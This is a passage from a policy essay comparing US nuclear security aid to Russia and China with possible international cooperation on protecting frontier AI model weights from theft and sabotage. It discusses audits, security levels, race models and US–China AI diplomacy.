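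All three accounts predict that Russia would get help and that Pakistan would have trouble getting it. The Soviet case supports Ding's account over one based on hostility between governments alone, and America's reasons for refusing to help China are evidence for the claim that complex locks reveal weapon designs. The evidence that regular contact is necessary is weaker, because it rests largely on comparing Russia with China, and the two differed in many other ways. For example, American officials in the early 1990s feared that Russia might lose control of its arsenal, but they had no comparable reason to fear this about China.

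### The Nunn–Lugar programme

Helping to protect a building requires less trust than opening up a warhead, and the United States spent billions of dollars on this kind of help. In 1991 Congress created the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, often called Nunn–Lugar after the two senators who proposed it. *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs* (Woolf, 2001) explains that the programme was meant to help the former Soviet republics transport, store and eliminate nuclear weapons safely and securely.

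Other departments developed related programmes alongside it. By 2003 the United States had provided $6.4 billion over a decade for work by the Defense, Energy and State departments in the former Soviet Union, according to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction*. The money had helped destroy 463 nuclear submarines, long-range bombers and strategic missiles. It also supplemented the pay of thousands of Russian weapons scientists. The Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2015) explains that programmes were aimed at scientists because they might otherwise sell their knowledge to countries that wanted such weapons.

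Destroying weapons is easier to verify than improving their security, because inspectors can count the pieces. It is less clear how much of the destruction would have happened without American money, since treaties already required Russia to make cuts. The money may have made those cuts faster or more certain.

### Protecting nuclear material in Russia

The Energy Department's main programme against theft dealt with uranium and plutonium. Its name, Material Protection, Control and Accounting, describes the three things it tried to improve:

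- **Protection:** fences around buildings and metal doors on the rooms where material is stored
- **Control:** badges that limit who can enter, and seals that show whether someone has opened a container
- **Accounting:** measuring equipment and databases that record how much material a building holds and where it is

The parts of a security system depend on each other. A guard at the gate can't stop an employee who carries out a few grams of nuclear material at a time if nobody knows how much the site should have.

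The department matched the improvements to the threat at each site. In 2001, GAO described the systems as less strict than American ones but able to stop a single employee or a small group of criminals. Such attackers are close to the one RAND had in mind for SL3, and far less capable than a state. The lower standard allowed the programme to reach more sites sooner.

The work started small, with the department's exchanges between American and Russian laboratories spending $14 million in fiscal years 1994 and 1995, according to GAO's 1996 report *Nuclear Nonproliferation*. The exchanges improved controls at two research reactors and began supplying several defence sites with monitors that could detect someone removing material. By February 2000 the department had installed systems in 113 of the 332 buildings in Russia and other former Soviet republics that it thought needed them. But most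 of the 113 held only small amounts of weapons-usable material, according to GAO's 2000 report, also titled *Nuclear Nonproliferation*.

Russia was most reluctant to admit Americans to the sites that held large amounts of material. GAO's 2001 report *Nuclear Nonproliferation* found that the Energy Department was improving security for 192 tonnes of material, while Russian worries about secrecy held up work on several hundred tonnes more. Two years later, American systems helped protect 32% of Russia's weapons-usable material. GAO reported that by then the Defense and Energy departments had committed more than $1.8 billion since 1992 to reducing threats from nuclear, biological and chemical sites in Russia. The auditors called progress slow and blamed Russia's refusal to open many sites to them.

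Warheads had a separate programme. By 2007 the US Energy and Defense departments reported that they had improved security at 62 Russian warhead sites and planned to help 35 more by the end of 2008, according to GAO. Russia still refused the Energy Department access to two nuclear material sites with many buildings and vast amounts of material. A thief could have chosen a building that had received no help, so the amount of unprotected material mattered more than the number of buildings upgraded.

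Even the number of finished buildings was misleading, because the department counted a building as secure once it had received limited improvements, even if more extensive ones were still to come. An agency that has to justify its budget every year has a reason to prefer a more generous count. GAO (2007) recommended a measure that reflected how much of the work was complete, and the department later adopted the recommendation.

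### Who would maintain the equipment

Security cameras protect a building for only a few years if nobody repairs them, so American law set January 2013 as the deadline for Russia to take over responsibility for maintaining the systems. In 2010 GAO found that the programme would probably miss the deadline and doubted that senior Russian leaders were committed to the cooperation. Congress moved the deadline to January 2018.

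American teams rated each of 25 Russian sites on seven things it would need to keep its security systems working, including training, spare parts, regular tests and knowledge of the costs. The number of high ratings rose by about half, and low ratings fell by about half, between the ratings GAO reported in 2010 and the last ones, mostly from 2012 to 2014. But many sites still had low scores. The teams' most common concerns included how quickly guards would respond, whether anyone tested the systems, and who would pay for them.

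The programme also tried to change national institutions by helping to write regulations, train inspectors, protect material in transit and persuade staff to take security seriously. At least 10 of its 11 national projects were complete or mostly complete when cooperation ended. That record looks better than the one at individual sites, but completing a project didn't ensure that sites obeyed the regulations. The auditors' sources mostly didn't know whether sites complied, and they thought the fines for violations were negligible.

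### How the cooperation with Russia ended

The main agreement for Nunn–Lugar work in Russia expired in June 2013, but joint work on nuclear material continued under another agreement. In December 2014, after Russia had invaded Ukraine and the United States had imposed sanctions, Russia ended nearly all of this work.

Some projects stopped halfway. One site hadn't finished installing several kilometres of new fencing, guard towers and sensors. It planned to complete the work, but the Americans could no longer check whether it did. At another site, Russia ended the cooperation before signing contracts for a $1 million project to move the guards closer to what they protected and a $300,000 update to the alarm software. These sums are small beside the more than $1 billion the Energy Department had spent on nuclear material sites in Russia.

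The US Congress made it harder to resume work in Russia. Since the 2015 budget year, it has largely prohibited the Energy Department's nuclear security agency from funding new work there. The energy secretary could at first waive the ban for national security reasons. Since the 2017 defence law, a waiver has required an urgent nuclear threat in Russia and the agreement of the defence and state secretaries. As of the 2020 audit, no energy secretary had issued a waiver.

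A little of the cooperation survived. The American agency kept exchanging advice with Russia's civilian nuclear regulator and gave technical support on 11 regulations. Officials decided that this wasn't assistance because the two sides shared the costs and both learned from it. People who knew the programme told the auditors that Russia would expect any future cooperation to be a similar partnership between equals, although Russian sites often couldn't afford the travel. They also said Russia wanted to discuss nuclear energy and science as well as security, a condition the United States had refused to accept.

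Politics was the largest obstacle in 2020, and relations have since worsened. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* describes how Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals.

### The exchanges with China

American help to China was smaller and came mainly through contacts between scientists. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) recalls that China came late to nuclear power and nuclear security and was eager to learn, and that the United States was eager to resume scientific ties that the 1949 revolution had cut. Hecker led the American side of the laboratory exchanges in the 1990s as director of Los Alamos, so he writes as a participant who believed in the work.

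Yanliang Pan writes in The Foreign Service Journal (2026) that American scientists and intelligence staff visited nearly all of China's nuclear weapons facilities. What they learned about the rock and tunnel depth at China's test site later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese weapons more precisely. In return, the Americans shared their methods of accounting for nuclear material and checking compliance with arms control agreements.

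That bargain shows why a country might refuse a visit even from people who sincerely want to help. Russian officials who kept Americans out of their most sensitive buildings may have left material poorly protected, but letting them in risked giving away secrets. The helper takes a risk too. In 1999 the Cox Report, written by a committee of the House of Representatives, accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and the laboratory exchanges ended amid the scandal. The report made contact with Chinese weapons scientists politically dangerous, whether or not the exchanges had leaked anything.

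Cooperation resumed in a less sensitive area. In January 2011 the two governments agreed to build a nuclear security training centre in Beijing, which opened in 2016. According to Thorpe, a fellow at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the centre teaches staff from across the Asia-Pacific region to test security equipment, detect intruders, respond to attacks and stop smugglers. These skills are useful at any reactor or storage site, and instructors can teach them without describing warheads.

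Universities also contributed. Between 2014 and 2020, Stanford ran a programme with Chinese agencies on subjects that included protection against nuclear and radiological terrorism (Brandt and Hecker, 2023, *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*).

Official cooperation on nuclear security has since lapsed because of the rivalry between the two countries. Experts still meet unofficially, and NTI and two Chinese organisations held the latest meeting at the Beijing centre on 28 and 29 July 2026. Participants discussed protection for new kinds of reactor and the use of AI at nuclear sites. Such meetings keep experts in touch, which matters if Ding is right about regular contact, but they can't provide funding for physical security or a way to inspect it.

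### Did the help make theft less likely?

There is good evidence that the American programmes changed Russian sites. Workers installed fences, cameras and databases, and the people GAO's auditors interviewed said these had significantly improved security. Many of them had run the programme or carried out its projects, which is a reason to discount their praise a little. The auditors also interviewed six outside experts, but Russia refused to let the auditors speak to its officials or visit its sites, and the CIA didn't give them the threat information they requested. Because records were incomplete, they couldn't determine how much of the planned work at the 25 sites was finished.

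It is harder to know what Russia would have done alone. The Stanley Center's *Strengthening International Nuclear Security Cooperation* judges the American work with Russia and China successful, but attributes the improvement in all three countries to their own efforts as well as joint ones. Russia was nearly bankrupt in the early 1990s and probably couldn't have paid for many of the first improvements. By 2014 it was much richer, so later American money may have replaced some Russian spending.

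The state of Russian sites after American funding ended is a rough test of whether the help had lasting effects. Some of the auditors' sources believed Russia was funding its sites adequately, while others doubted that it had replaced the American contribution. The outside experts thought sites had probably kept up their defences against outsiders but were neglecting theft by their own staff. Managers preferred to spend on guards and on activities that earned money. If the experts are right, American help brought lasting protection mainly against threats that Russian managers already recognised. But almost no Americans have been inside the sites since 2014, so this is informed opinion rather than observation.

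Counting thefts doesn't settle the matter either. Police seized stolen material in the 1990s, including 2.7 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in Prague in 1994, and later seizures were smaller. That could mean fewer people were stealing, or that smugglers were getting better at avoiding the police. Better accounting can also make security look worse, because a site that starts measuring its material properly may discover losses from years before.

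The most important event, the theft of enough material for a bomb, is so rare that its absence is only weak evidence that the programme worked. Suppose the annual chance of such a theft was 2% without the programme, and the programme either halved it or did nothing. The chance of twenty years without a theft would be 82% if the programme worked and 67% if it didn't. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should then be only 55% confident that the programme worked. Even this small increase assumes that any theft would have been discovered.

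We could learn more from staged thefts. A team playing a dishonest employee can repeatedly try to smuggle out a dummy container, before and after a security improvement, and record how often the alarms detect it. The American programme encouraged such tests, but when it ended, one of its most common concerns was still whether sites ran them properly.

A government may have to decide without that evidence. If a nuclear explosion in a city would cost $1 trillion, a figure chosen only for illustration, lowering the total chance of one by a tenth of a percentage point would justify spending $1 billion, but records of thefts could never confirm a change that small.

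## Whether countries could help one another secure AI

The United States paid to guard Russian uranium partly because a thief could have used it anywhere. A similar argument applies to frontier AI:

1. A theft or act of sabotage at any frontier developer can endanger people in every country.
2. Some countries know more than others about preventing it.
3. A country can pass on that knowledge without passing on AI capability or its own secrets.
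4. Better protection doesn't make the recipient more dangerous in some other way.
5. A country that knows more about security therefore serves its own interests by helping.

The fourth premise is easy to leave out, and it matters most when the recipient is a rival.

### Does a theft abroad endanger the helper?

The first premise is in one respect stronger for AI than for uranium, because a uranium thief still has to build a bomb. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, makes the same point about hacking tools. Anyone who steals the code of a cyberweapon has the weapon itself, while a thief with the design of a physical weapon may lack the materials to make it. Criminals have already stolen hacking tools from the US government and used them.

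The theft of a model is also harder to detect and undo than the theft of uranium. A nuclear site can weigh its uranium to check whether any is missing, and police can recover what was stolen. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, and nobody can be sure of recovering every copy. Accounting for material was a third of the American programme in Russia. The nearest equivalent for AI is a log of who opened the weights and how much data left the building, which has to reveal a theft while it is happening.

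The premise fails for many models, however. Several leading Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their strongest models, so nobody needs to steal them. Helping those developers would protect only their unreleased models and algorithmic insights, and would make sabotage harder. A developer far behind the frontier also has little that a thief couldn't get elsewhere. If theft is a weakest-link problem, help is most valuable for the few developers with unreleased models near the frontier. Most of them are in the United States and China, so if the United States modelled a programme on the one in Russia, it would soon have to consider helping its main competitor.

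### Who would teach whom?

By 1994 the United States had guarded nuclear sites for about half a century and could offer methods it used itself. Nobody has comparable experience running an SL5 data centre. If American developers are at about SL3, the US government would be offering foreign companies protection that American companies haven't fully installed. Governments know how to run classified buildings, vet staff and catch spies, but most engineers who understand large AI clusters work for private companies, which may not want to lend them to a competitor.

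Private ownership also complicates agreements between governments. A Russian ministry could promise that an institute it controlled would install new seals, but a government that doesn't know what happens inside its AI companies can't promise much on their behalf. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China and technology specialist Paul Triolo says that before Washington and Beijing can notify each other of AI accidents, each needs rules that make its own companies report serious incidents.

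The United States and China could learn from each other. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) noted that all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting, while American policymakers were still discussing the idea. China's experience could help the United States design its own rules.

### What a helper gives away

The same RAND commentary warns that many techniques for making AI safer also make it more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback can train a model to respect freedom or to follow Communist Party ideology. A test of a model's hacking ability can also serve as training material for hacking. Research into how models work internally has in a few cases led to more efficient designs, which would help Chinese developers who are short of advanced chips.

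Those examples concern the behaviour of models. But most measures against theft, such as requiring two people to approve access to a file, don't make a model more capable. The greater danger in sharing security methods is that the helping country exposes its own defences. That danger grows with the complexity of the measure, as it did with nuclear locks.

| Measure | What the recipient has to learn | What the helper may reveal |
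|---|---|---|
| Two people must approve access to the weights | A rule | Almost nothing |
| A limit on outgoing data | The idea, then the right setting for its own servers | Little, if the helper keeps its own limit secret |
| Staff vetting | How to interview and investigate people | What its counterintelligence service looks for |
| A tamper-resistant module for weights | A hardware design and years of test results | Where its own modules might be weak |
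| Confidential computing across a training cluster | How particular chips and software work together | Details of advanced chips |

The first two measures could reach a rival through a public speech, as the idea of a coded lock reached the Soviet Union. The last two would probably need long contact between engineers. Sharing them would also conflict with American export controls, which restrict China's access to the most advanced chips. If the protection is part of the chip, a country can't share it without also supplying the chip.

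This weakens the case for a large programme of help to a rival. Simple measures are safe to share, but RAND and others have already published many of them. Complex measures would add more, but a government has the most reason to keep those to itself. Cooperation could still help with knowledge that falls between the two, such as how a company persuaded researchers to give up local copies of the weights.

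If Ding is right that complex help depends on earlier contact, the United States and China may need to start talking before they know what they want to share. RAND's commentary draws that lesson from the nuclear cases and recommends starting with less technical subjects, including risk management rules, incident reporting and the "red lines" beyond which a model's behaviour would cause greater concern.

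Academics already have plenty of contact across borders. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, reports that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries. In AI safety research, China has been the United States' largest foreign partner since 2017. But researchers who co-write papers on model behaviour may have no experience of protecting a company's model weights. Cooperation on security would require contact between security engineers, and their employers have good reason to keep them apart.

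### When the recipient may be the thief

China may want to steal American models, whereas Russia had plenty of uranium and no need to steal America's. In May 2026, TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported that the White House had recently accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology. If the US government taught Chinese companies how to withstand a state attack, Chinese spies could learn what defenses to expect at American companies.

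The security experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a national strategy for deterring foreign states from theft and sabotage as their top priority. Two countries that deter each other can still share an interest in keeping criminals and terrorists from getting frontier models. In May 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States and China would set up a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models".

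RAND's security levels suggest limiting help to SL3. Measures at that level, like the American improvements in Russia, should keep out criminal gangs and a single dishonest employee but probably not a leading intelligence agency. This limit also partly answers the objection that helping a rival protect its models would shut out the helper's own spies. The separation isn't exact, since a measure that stops a gang will also slow down an intelligence agency.

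Governments have a reason to care about access to a rival's AI projects even if they never intend to steal anything. A government that knows its rival is behind has room to be careful, but without that access it may assume the rival is ahead.

Agreements are also harder to reach when countries can't check one another's compliance. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) discusses Coe and Vaynman's argument that arms control often fails because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance would also expose military secrets. Stronger security could worsen this problem, because an isolated building that admits almost nobody is hard to inspect. It could also ease the problem, since a server that can prove which software it is running might let a state show compliance without letting inspectors copy its model weights.

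Helping a rival secure its AI could do the helper more harm than good if it even slightly raises the chance that the rival overtakes the helper. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals have a 5% chance each year of stealing the rival's unreleased model, and that the theft would cost the helper $20 billion. Help that halves this chance saves the helper an average of $500 million a year, or $450 million after subtracting $50 million a year for the help itself. If being overtaken would cost the helper $100 billion, the help is worthwhile only if it raises the annual chance of being overtaken by less than 0.45 percentage points.

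Nobody can measure an effect that small. Officials will probably decide according to how much they trust the recipient, which favours allies.

### Would a better-protected rival take more risks?

RAND's commentary compares safety techniques to seatbelts and brakes, which can encourage a driver to go faster. American officials worried that giving Pakistan nuclear locks could have a similar effect.

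*Safety Not Guaranteed* models this effect mathematically. Two hostile states compete to use a new technology first. In each period, a state can wait and learn more, use a cautious version, or use a more powerful version that is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster for both. Making the powerful version safer reduces the risk directly, but it may also tempt a state to use that version when it would otherwise have chosen the cautious one. The total risk can then rise, as it does when a government assembles its nuclear weapons because it trusts its new locks.

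In the model, improvements are more likely to reduce the total risk when the two states are very hostile. Such states are quicker to use the dangerous version anyway, so an improvement does less to make them incautious. This is awkward for anyone planning to help, because voters are least willing to help a very hostile rival.

The model covers accidents that happen when a state uses a technology. Theft could work similarly if a government was holding back a dangerous AI project because it feared the system would be stolen. But if the government was going to train the system anyway, better security would only make theft less likely. There is little public evidence that fear of theft has stopped any leading developer from training an AI system, so the first case may be rare.

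*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment with human players that gives some support to the idea that visible caution matters. The opponent's previous move was the strongest predictor of whether a player chose unsafe development. A player's position in the race mattered too. The maximum level of private risk, set at 60% or 90%, made no significant difference.

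The findings about opponents and race position came from exploratory analyses, after the study's two planned hypotheses had failed, so they need to be replicated. Players in a game are also a poor substitute for governments. Still, the findings fit the assurance game, in which each side is willing to be careful if it can see that the other is.

### Sharing knowledge to prevent a race

*The IAEA Solution* (2022), by Stafford and Trager, examines whether the leader in a technology race could persuade a rival to stop competing by sharing knowledge. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for help with civilian nuclear technology, and the agency also helps them make that technology safer and more secure. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and nine have done so, though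 alliances and other pressures also helped discourage the rest.

In the model, two states decide in each period whether to do research. Research costs money, sometimes produces a discovery, and sometimes causes a failure that harms both states. Each discovery is worth α per period. If both states have it, they get α/2 each, and if only the leader has it, it gets all of α. One unknown future discovery will be transformative. The state that makes it gains τ in every later period and the other loses κ.

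The states can avoid a race with the following bargain:

- The state that is behind stops doing research.
- Each time the leader discovers something, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap stays the same.
- If either side breaks the deal, both go back to doing whatever they would have done without one, which may mean racing to the end.

Cash payments wouldn't work as well as sharing knowledge. Once the leader was far enough ahead, the other state could no longer threaten to catch up, and the leader would stop paying. The other state can foresee this, so it would refuse the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the other state close enough for its threat to remain believable.

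The bargain sometimes requires a gap that is neither too small nor too large. In one of the paper's examples, research costs 1 per period and has a 40% chance of producing a discovery. Each discovery is worth 0.9 per period and has a 10% chance of being the transformative one. Winning is worth 1 per period and losing costs 4.

| Leader's advantage | Does the leader prefer the deal? | Does the other state? | Result |
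|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | Yes | No, it has a good chance of winning | Race |
| 2 discoveries | Yes | Yes | Deal |
| 3 or more | No, it is likely to win anyway | Yes | Race |

Higher stakes can make a deal easier to reach, because the more a leader stands to lose from coming second, the more it will give up to remove even a modest chance of that. The deal can also hold when neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

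The model supports help between rivals only under specific conditions. It assumes that the trailing state will accept coming second, which China shows no sign of doing. It also leaves out theft, which lets a state catch up without a deal and gives the leader a reason to secure its own models first. It doesn't include spending on safety or security either, although its authors expect that there would be less pressure to cut corners if a rival stopped racing.

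Security advice would be a weak incentive for a government to give up a race, because the government will want something that raises its income or power, and a better way to store model weights does neither. Security advice could still be a useful addition to such a bargain, as it is in the nuclear treaty.

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) criticises the model for treating knowledge as a single amount that one state transfers to another. Which knowledge a country shares, and how, can also tell the recipient something about its intentions. Sharing a way to secure AI systems is very different from sharing a faster training method. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists sharing safety and security research among possible ways to reduce racing between nations for researchers to investigate.

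### Which subjects could rivals work on together?

Bucknall and colleagues approached the problem by subject. They asked whether cooperation in an area of technical AI safety could do any of four things:

- advance the most capable AI systems in the world
- help a rival catch up or pull ahead
- expose other sensitive information, such as weaknesses in a country's power grid
- give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software

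They applied these tests to four areas.

| Area | Example | Main concerns | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving how much computing power a company used to train a model | Inspectors may learn about hardware and security; a partner may hide a way to cheat | Less difficult |
| Protocols and best practices | An agreed definition of an AI incident | Countries may steer a standard to suit their own companies | Less difficult |
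| Shared infrastructure | An international computing cluster | A partner may misuse it or tamper with it | More difficult |
| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can hack | The methods may reveal secrets or show how to get more out of a model | More difficult |

Bucknall and colleagues class the protection of model weights under protocols and suggest three possible joint projects: cryptographic methods designed for very large sets of weights, ways for an outsider to check a company's security without gaining access to the weights, and common specifications for the hardware modules that would protect the weights. They point out that countries have long agreed on international encryption standards while keeping their own systems secret.

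The three projects don't look equally safe. An encryption method should remain secure when everyone knows how it works, so rivals can examine it together. Checking a company's security is harder to do safely. The study warns that inspectors who visit a data centre to count chips might learn what security systems it has, and inspectors examining those systems would learn more. Remote cryptographic proof could reduce the problem, but someone would first have to show that it works on real AI hardware.

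The hardware project could also help countries verify a treaty. Devices that measure computing use for a treaty have to resist tampering by the country that owns the building, just as modules that hold weights have to resist tampering by thieves, so research on one could help the other. This overlap would also make each country suspect the other of planting a backdoor. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people who find flaws.

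Their verdicts are informed judgements about risk. They didn't estimate how much each kind of cooperation would achieve, and they judged protocols as a whole rather than judging the security of model weights separately. A joint standard might be safe to write mainly because it contains only what both sides already knew. It would still be useful if it led a careless developer to adopt familiar measures.

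### Matching the help to the recipient

The table gives a rough judgement for three kinds of recipient.

| Help | Ally | Country that hosts a data centre | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published standards | Yes | Yes, as a condition of hosting | Yes |
| Training | Yes, including specialist skills | Yes, for guards and operators | Basic subjects only |
| Joint testing | Yes, of models and defences | Yes, of the building and its staff | Some model tests, but not defences |
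| Threat intelligence | Yes, including some secrets | Warnings about particular attacks | Warnings about criminals |
| Money | Rarely needed | Only if the host is poor | Very hard to justify |

Allies are the easiest to help because their governments already exchange secrets and their spies are less of a threat. They also have a common interest in security, since a developer may have offices and staff in several allied countries. The main difficulty is commercial, because American companies might object if their government helped a French competitor more than it helped them.

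An agency could still help an ally without revealing everything it knows, by copying the negative guidance that American scientists gave France. A developer in the allied country would describe its planned defences to the agency, whose experts would name the parts they would attack first.

A country that hosts a data centre might not develop frontier models itself. An American company might store a copy of its weights there to serve local customers. If the United States helps secure the site, it protects an American model and mostly avoids strengthening a competitor. Such help is also the closest match to the fences and guards of the nuclear programme. The United States has more influence here than it had in Russia, because it can make the supply of advanced chips depend on an inspection.

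However, the host government physically controls the building. It could send people in or pressure local staff, and fences would not stop it. Tamper-resistant hardware would help more, as would a rule against keeping the most dangerous models abroad.

Financial aid has a much smaller role than it had in the 1990s, when Russia was nearly bankrupt. China can afford to protect its own developers, and so can most countries rich enough to host a large data centre, so aid would add little to what they would spend anyway. Paying a foreign developer would also subsidise a private competitor.

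That leaves advice as the main form of help for a rival. This advice could cover the measures up to SL3 and the tricks criminals use. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is already public, so Chinese engineers can read it without any agreement, although they would have to learn what it leaves out themselves.

### What countries had arranged by October 2026

Allied cyber agencies have published advice together. In November 2023 the British and American agencies issued guidelines for developing AI systems securely, and agencies from more than a dozen other countries endorsed them. In April 2024 the NSA's AI Security Center published more detailed guidance, written with other American agencies and partners in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. It recommends keeping weights in a separate, tightly restricted area, though it is written for organisations that run AI systems made by someone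 else. A frontier developer can use the advice for free but still has to find the money and staff to follow it.

Government AI institutes have mostly worked together on testing models. The American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in December 2024. A wider network of institutes has run a trial exercise with testing software from Britain and Singapore. Such tests can show that a model is dangerous enough to need better protection, but they don't assess how well it is protected. The institutes would be well placed to add that work, since they already have contacts inside the companies.

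Developers from several countries, including Zhipu AI of China, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which accompanied the Seoul summit in May 2024. The commitments include investing in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards to protect unreleased model weights. They create a shared expectation, but no government promised to help anyone meet it.

Cooperation between the United States and China has been narrower. Their officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The American statement uses the term "super intelligence", while the Chinese one uses "AI". According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both describe the purpose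 as exchanging views on risks and benefits. The next exchange had not taken place as of early October, but the White House said it would happen by November.

The AI passages in the two statements don't mention helping developers protect their models. Bessent's remark in May about keeping models from non-state actors came closest, but the September wording doesn't repeat it. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the incident channel had no starting date and the governments hadn't explained which incidents would count or what they would tell each other.

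Experts who spoke to VOA expected the dialogue to avoid technological cooperation. They suggested using the dialogue when an AI agent from one country breaks into computers in the other, or an accidental cyberattack shuts down a hospital. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

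The channel could still help after a theft. If criminals copied an American model, a warning would give Chinese hospitals and banks time to prepare, and vice versa. But the developer would first have to notice the theft and admit it to its own government. That government would then have to tell a rival that a dangerous model had been stolen, knowing that the rival's spies might start looking for a copy.
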